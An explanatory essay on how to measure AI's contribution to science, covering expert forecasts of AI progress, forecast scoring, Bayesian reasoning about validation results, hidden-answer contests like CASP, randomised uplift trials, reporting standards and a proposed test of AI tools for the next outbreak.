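The result of a test can depend on the detailed rules for what counts as success. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the over 330 specialists on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does. The Clay institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

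Dan Mayland, a forecaster with an unusually accurate record, noticed the two-year wait and put the chance of a "yes" by 2027 at 2%, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, so the Clay institute cannot recognise it before September 2028. The correct answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be "no", even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

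The institute itself has made a wording mistake. It asked panelists what share of the panel would agree in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and at first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. That was wrong because if every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

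### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has an answer, the Brier score measures how far off each forecast was:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table applies this score to the Millennium Prize question, assuming that the Clay institute recognises no AI solution by 2027 but recognises one by 2030.

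| Deadline and assumed outcome | Median expert | Score | Mayland | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, no | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 2030, yes | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.33 | | 0.18 |

On these assumptions, the experts would do worse than someone who answered 50% both times. But two questions about the same event are far too few to rank anyone, and events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% should still happen about one time in five.

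Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 by claiming 10% to look sceptical or 50% to look open-minded. When a public figure says that AI "could" cure most diseases within a decade, the claim cannot be scored because it gives no probability.

Groups can make well-calibrated forecasts across many questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some high-stakes areas.

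### What forecasters expect

Experts expect AI to spread quickly through research but to affect health slowly. The table combines forecasts from two surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* is based on a survey in June and July 2026.

| Indicator | Median expert forecast |
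|---|---|
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI (3% in 2022) | About 30% in 2030 |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030, 25% in 2040 |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria (2.5 million in 2023) | In 2050, 500,000 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow |
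| US life expectancy (79 in 2023) | In 2100, 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow |

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Amodei's prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected three infectious diseases to kill half a million people in 2050. Many panelists blamed poverty and weak health systems, which a new drug would not fix. Experienced forecasters were more optimistic than the experts about AI-discovered drugs, which they expected to account for 45% of drug sales in 2040.

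Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders predict. The leaders have so far been more accurate about AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that experts, experienced forecasters and the public had nearly all expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that his company might solve a Millennium Prize problem within a year and a half. OpenAI solved one after about 20 months.

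Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions from an earlier tournament. It found that experts and experienced forecasters were about equally accurate, and that both underestimated AI progress.

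The panelists' reasons suggest where they went wrong on mathematics. Many of those who gave the Millennium Prize question a low chance pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That base rate was accurate, but it came from a period when only people were working on the problems. Panelists who gave the question a higher chance often stressed that people can check a proof.

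Forecasts about science should not all be raised by the same amount. Todd himself argued early on that very powerful AI could arrive by 2030, and many of the predictions he checked concern benchmarks and company revenue. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Drug sales in 2030 depend more on trials already under way than on what the newest models can do.

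AI can now make such forecasts cheaply. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out chance. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025. A research funder could therefore attach dozens of scored forecasts to every project it supports. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cautions that it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how many people would die if AI progress were rapid. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because only one of the scenarios will happen.

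### How far each result should change your mind

A result is strong evidence that a tool is useful if useful tools often produce it and useless ones rarely do. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new tools are useful, and 90% of the useful tools and 80% of the useless ones have high reported scores. Then 45 useful tools and 760 useless ones have high scores. About 5.6% of these 805 tools are useful, hardly more than the 5% of all new tools that are.

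Now suppose that 90% of useful tools and 10% of useless ones pass external validation. Of the 1,000 tools, 45 useful and 95 useless ones pass, so a tool that passes has a 32% chance of being useful. The table adds two results and a more optimistic starting point. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Result | Useful tools with this result | Useless tools with this result | Chance it is useful, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
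|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reported score | 90% | 80% | 5.6% | 53% |
| Passes one external validation | 90% | 10% | 32% | 90% |
| Also passes a second, independent one | 90% | 10% | 81% | 99% |
| Fails its first external validation | 10% | 90% | 0.6% | 10% |

A high score alone doesn't change an optimist's or a sceptic's view much, so they will still disagree after seeing it. Two external validations bring their views fairly close together.

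The 81% figure assumes that the two tests are independent. A network that relies on the direction from which a chest X-ray was taken, for example, could pass both. If 70% of the useless tools that passed the first test also passed the second, the chance that a tool is useful would rise only from 32% to 38%. A second test is most valuable when it doesn't share the flaws that could have let a useless tool pass the first.

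### Contests with hidden answers

The longest-running example of a test that is hard to game is CASP, an international contest in predicting protein structures that biologists have held every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have determined a structure, or are about to, give the organisers the protein's sequence but withhold the structure. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratory results. No team can train on the answers or choose only the proteins that suit its method.

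In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92 out of 100 in this contest, where a score of about 90 is comparable to laboratory accuracy. Biologists accepted within days that the result was important. They would have had good reason to wait before accepting it if DeepMind had chosen the proteins itself.

The latest international protein structure prediction contest ended in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes involved in immunity. A first place shows that a method beat its rivals, but in a difficult category even the winner's predictions may be too inaccurate for a drug designer to rely on.

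Keeping the answers hidden matters even more when testing AI agents that can search databases. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked coding agents to predict protein structures. They did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without it. Using databases is legitimate, as biologists do it too, but finding a close relative of the target is weaker evidence of ability than predicting the structure of an unfamiliar protein. The agents were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts, so scoring only each agent's best attempt would overstate their ability.

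Other sciences could run contests like CASP wherever laboratories regularly produce results that nobody can guess from published work. Such a contest tests the accuracy of predictions, the second of the five levels of contribution, but not whether biologists make discoveries sooner because they have those predictions.

### New experiments and random audits

In most fields, researchers have to run new experiments to test an AI system's hypotheses because the answers aren't known yet. A laboratory could mix 50 suggestions from an AI system with 50 from experienced scientists and test them all without telling the experimenters where each came from. Without the scientists' suggestions as a baseline, a 30% success rate could mean that the AI's suggestions were good or that the question was easy.

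Suppose a laboratory tests 50 suggestions from an AI and 50 from scientists, and 15 of the AI's work compared with 10 of the scientists'. The AI would lead by at least that much about one time in seven even if both sources were equally good. Reliably telling a 30% success rate from 20% takes about 300 suggestions from each source. A laboratory with a fast automated test could manage that in weeks, but a group that needs three months for each experiment could not. This is partly why much of the laboratory evidence consists of individual success stories.

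Readers also learn little from success stories unless they know how many attempts were made. Two companies might each announce 20 solved problems after one tried 40 and the other tried 20,000. A company should disclose how many problems it tried, as OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts. It should also disclose how many times it ran the model on each problem and how much people helped.

Outside specialists can then check a random sample. If they find no serious error in 60 manuscripts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the manuscripts contain one. At two weeks per manuscript, 30 specialists could finish in a month. The company must not choose the sample, and the specialists should publish the result even if they find many errors. The audit measures only how often the output is right. Specialists still have to judge whether it matters, because a thousand correct theorems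 may be of no interest.

### Trials with and without AI

Randomised trials can show whether AI makes people faster, because they assign its use at random. In a 2025 trial, METR studied experienced programmers on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. AI slowed them by 19%, although they felt faster.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools later that year. It estimated that AI saved programmers from the original trial about 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought both estimates were probably too low because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and avoided submitting the tasks on which they expected it to help most. As tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them for comparison.

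Because AI is freely available, people in a trial's comparison group may use it secretly. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to seven hours and 40% of the comparison group use it anyway, that group will average 8.8 hours, and the measured saving will be about 20% instead of 30%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring AI use and comparing people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used AI. It also recommends defining quality in advance and using graders who don't know which work involved AI.

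Many comparisons fall well short of this. *Dr. Claw* (2026) describes an AI workspace for researchers and compares it with other ways of working, based on seven AI researchers who had doctorates or were studying for them. The software recorded how long they took with the workspace, but they reported from memory how long similar work had taken without it. METR's trial is a reason to put little trust in such a comparison.

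The largest trial among scientists measured revisions to papers rather than discoveries. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, analysed 31,020 preprints from 2024 and, for a random half, emailed the authors AI-written feedback. Those who received feedback posted 12.55% more revisions over the following month. Because revisions were rare, this amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 80 in total. The benefit was clearest for researchers outside English-speaking countries and those early in their careers. The other half received no email, so a reminder that somebody had read the paper could explain part of the effect.

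Laboratory trials are rarer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one in which beginners spent up to eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, with either a language model or only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the whole sequence, so AI gave no detectable advantage. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks.

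Beginners gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast between the two trials fits scientists' reports that AI has helped them less with lab work than with desk work. Neither trial involved working scientists, who need less help with technique and may gain more from AI's ideas.

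Even a perfect trial of individuals would not show that a science had sped up, because people who work faster may only lengthen the queue for the next stage. A funder could test for a wider speed-up by randomising whole laboratories. For example, it could give 100 laboratories generous access to AI now and another 100 the same access three years later, then compare how many of each group's findings are confirmed independently. The second group would probably buy some AI in the meantime, so the trial would measure the effect of having more of it.

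### Do reporting standards help?

Reporting standards make studies easier to check, but there is little evidence that publishing a standard improves research by itself. Three cover medical AI. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. PROBAST+AI (2025) updates the questions that reviewers use to judge risk of bias. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials, such as which software version the researchers used and how they examined its errors.

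Under the original TRIPOD, which dates from 2015, researchers should publish the full model. Five years later, during the pandemic, the papers behind most of the new models in the BMJ review still left out the equation. Andaur Navarro and colleagues found in 2022 that papers on machine learning models in medicine typically reported only about 39% of the items TRIPOD requires.

Randomised trials of medical AI are better reported. Martindale and colleagues checked 65 of them in 2024 and found that the typical trial reported 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. Only ten of the 65 mentioned using the checklist, so the good reporting may be due to the care of researchers who run randomised trials rather than to the checklist. A journal could test whether checklists improve reporting by sending an automated TRIPOD+AI check to a random half of its authors before review, much as Wang and colleagues sent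 feedback on preprints.

A complete report can still describe a bad study. A team could satisfy every item on a reporting checklist and state that its uninfected patients were children. Its model would still fail on adults, but a reader of the report would notice the problem.

### Early and late indicators

Hours saved, benchmark scores and the number of drug candidates respond to AI within months, but a forecaster can rely on them only if they predict something that matters. Drug approvals, deaths and life expectancy matter in themselves, but they take decades to respond and have many causes. If US life expectancy reaches 85, better diets or cheaper insurance might explain much of the increase.

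Intermediate measures, such as Phase II success rates, are the most useful compromise. Raminderpal Singh, writing in the trade press, expected Phase III results to become the definitive test of AI-discovered drugs in 2026. A few successes would show that AI can help produce a working drug, but not that it does so more often than other methods. Phase II success rates will allow that comparison sooner. If about 30% of drugs normally pass Phase II, it would take roughly 80 completed trials of AI-discovered drugs to show reliably that AI has raised the rate to 45%. Ten had been completed by the end of 2023.

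Forecasters should say in advance which early results would change their forecasts of later ones. AI-discovered drugs have already done well in Phase I trials without doing better than other drugs in Phase II, so another good Phase I result should hardly raise anyone's estimate of how many drugs regulators will approve.

### A test for the next outbreak

Researchers could use the next serious outbreak to repeat the experiment of 2020 under better conditions, but only if they prepare beforehand. Hospitals in, say, five countries would agree now on common records and obtain ethical approval. The test would start automatically when the World Health Organization declares an emergency over a new respiratory virus. As in the UK audio study, the organisers would fix the analysis plan before seeing any results.

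| Task | Baseline | Criterion for success |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which hospital patients will die | A formula using only age and oxygen level, and the NEWS2 score | Higher net benefit than both in at least four of the five countries |
| Detect infection on chest scans | The swab test as hospitals actually receive it | Equally accurate results at least 12 hours sooner |
| Forecast cases | Next week's number equals this week's | Smaller errors while cases are rising, and 95% ranges that contain the true number about 95% of the time |
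| Choose existing drugs to try | A list from specialist doctors, and a random draw from approved drugs | A higher share that helps infected animals, followed by trials in patients |

Developers would have 60 days from the start to submit a finished tool, and the organisers would test it only on patients admitted after that. A reliable result would require data on at least 100 deaths in each country. If 14% of hospital patients die, that means about 700 patients per country, which large hospitals could admit within weeks in a bad wave.

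Every task should have three kinds of entrant, all given the same records: AI agents working alone, human specialists working without AI agents, and specialists and agents working together. This could help show whether the tools of 2020 failed for lack of skill or for lack of data. If the agents beat the baseline and the specialists don't, the tools probably lacked skill. If no entrant beats it, the records probably contain too little information for better models to have helped.

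A tool that passes would enter a randomised trial. Half the hospitals would receive its predictions immediately, and the other half would receive them a month later. The organisers would compare deaths and intensive care use between the two groups, and would keep checking for drift until the trial ended.

Drugs are the hardest part to judge because even RECOVERY reported on only about ten treatments in two years. Suppose five slots went to the AI's choices and five to the doctors', and 30% of the AI's drugs worked compared with 10% of the doctors'. The expected successes would be 1.5 and 0.5, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Animal tests allow many more comparisons but may mislead, as the tests in monkey kidney cells did, so the organisers should report both and draw weaker conclusions from the animal results.

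The organisers would collect forecasts of the results before the test began and publish every entry, including the failures. The network would also need funding in years without an outbreak. It could justify that funding by running the same test on influenza every winter, when hospitals already need to know which patients are in danger. A team whose tool predicts no better than age and oxygen level for a familiar virus would have little reason to expect success with a new one.
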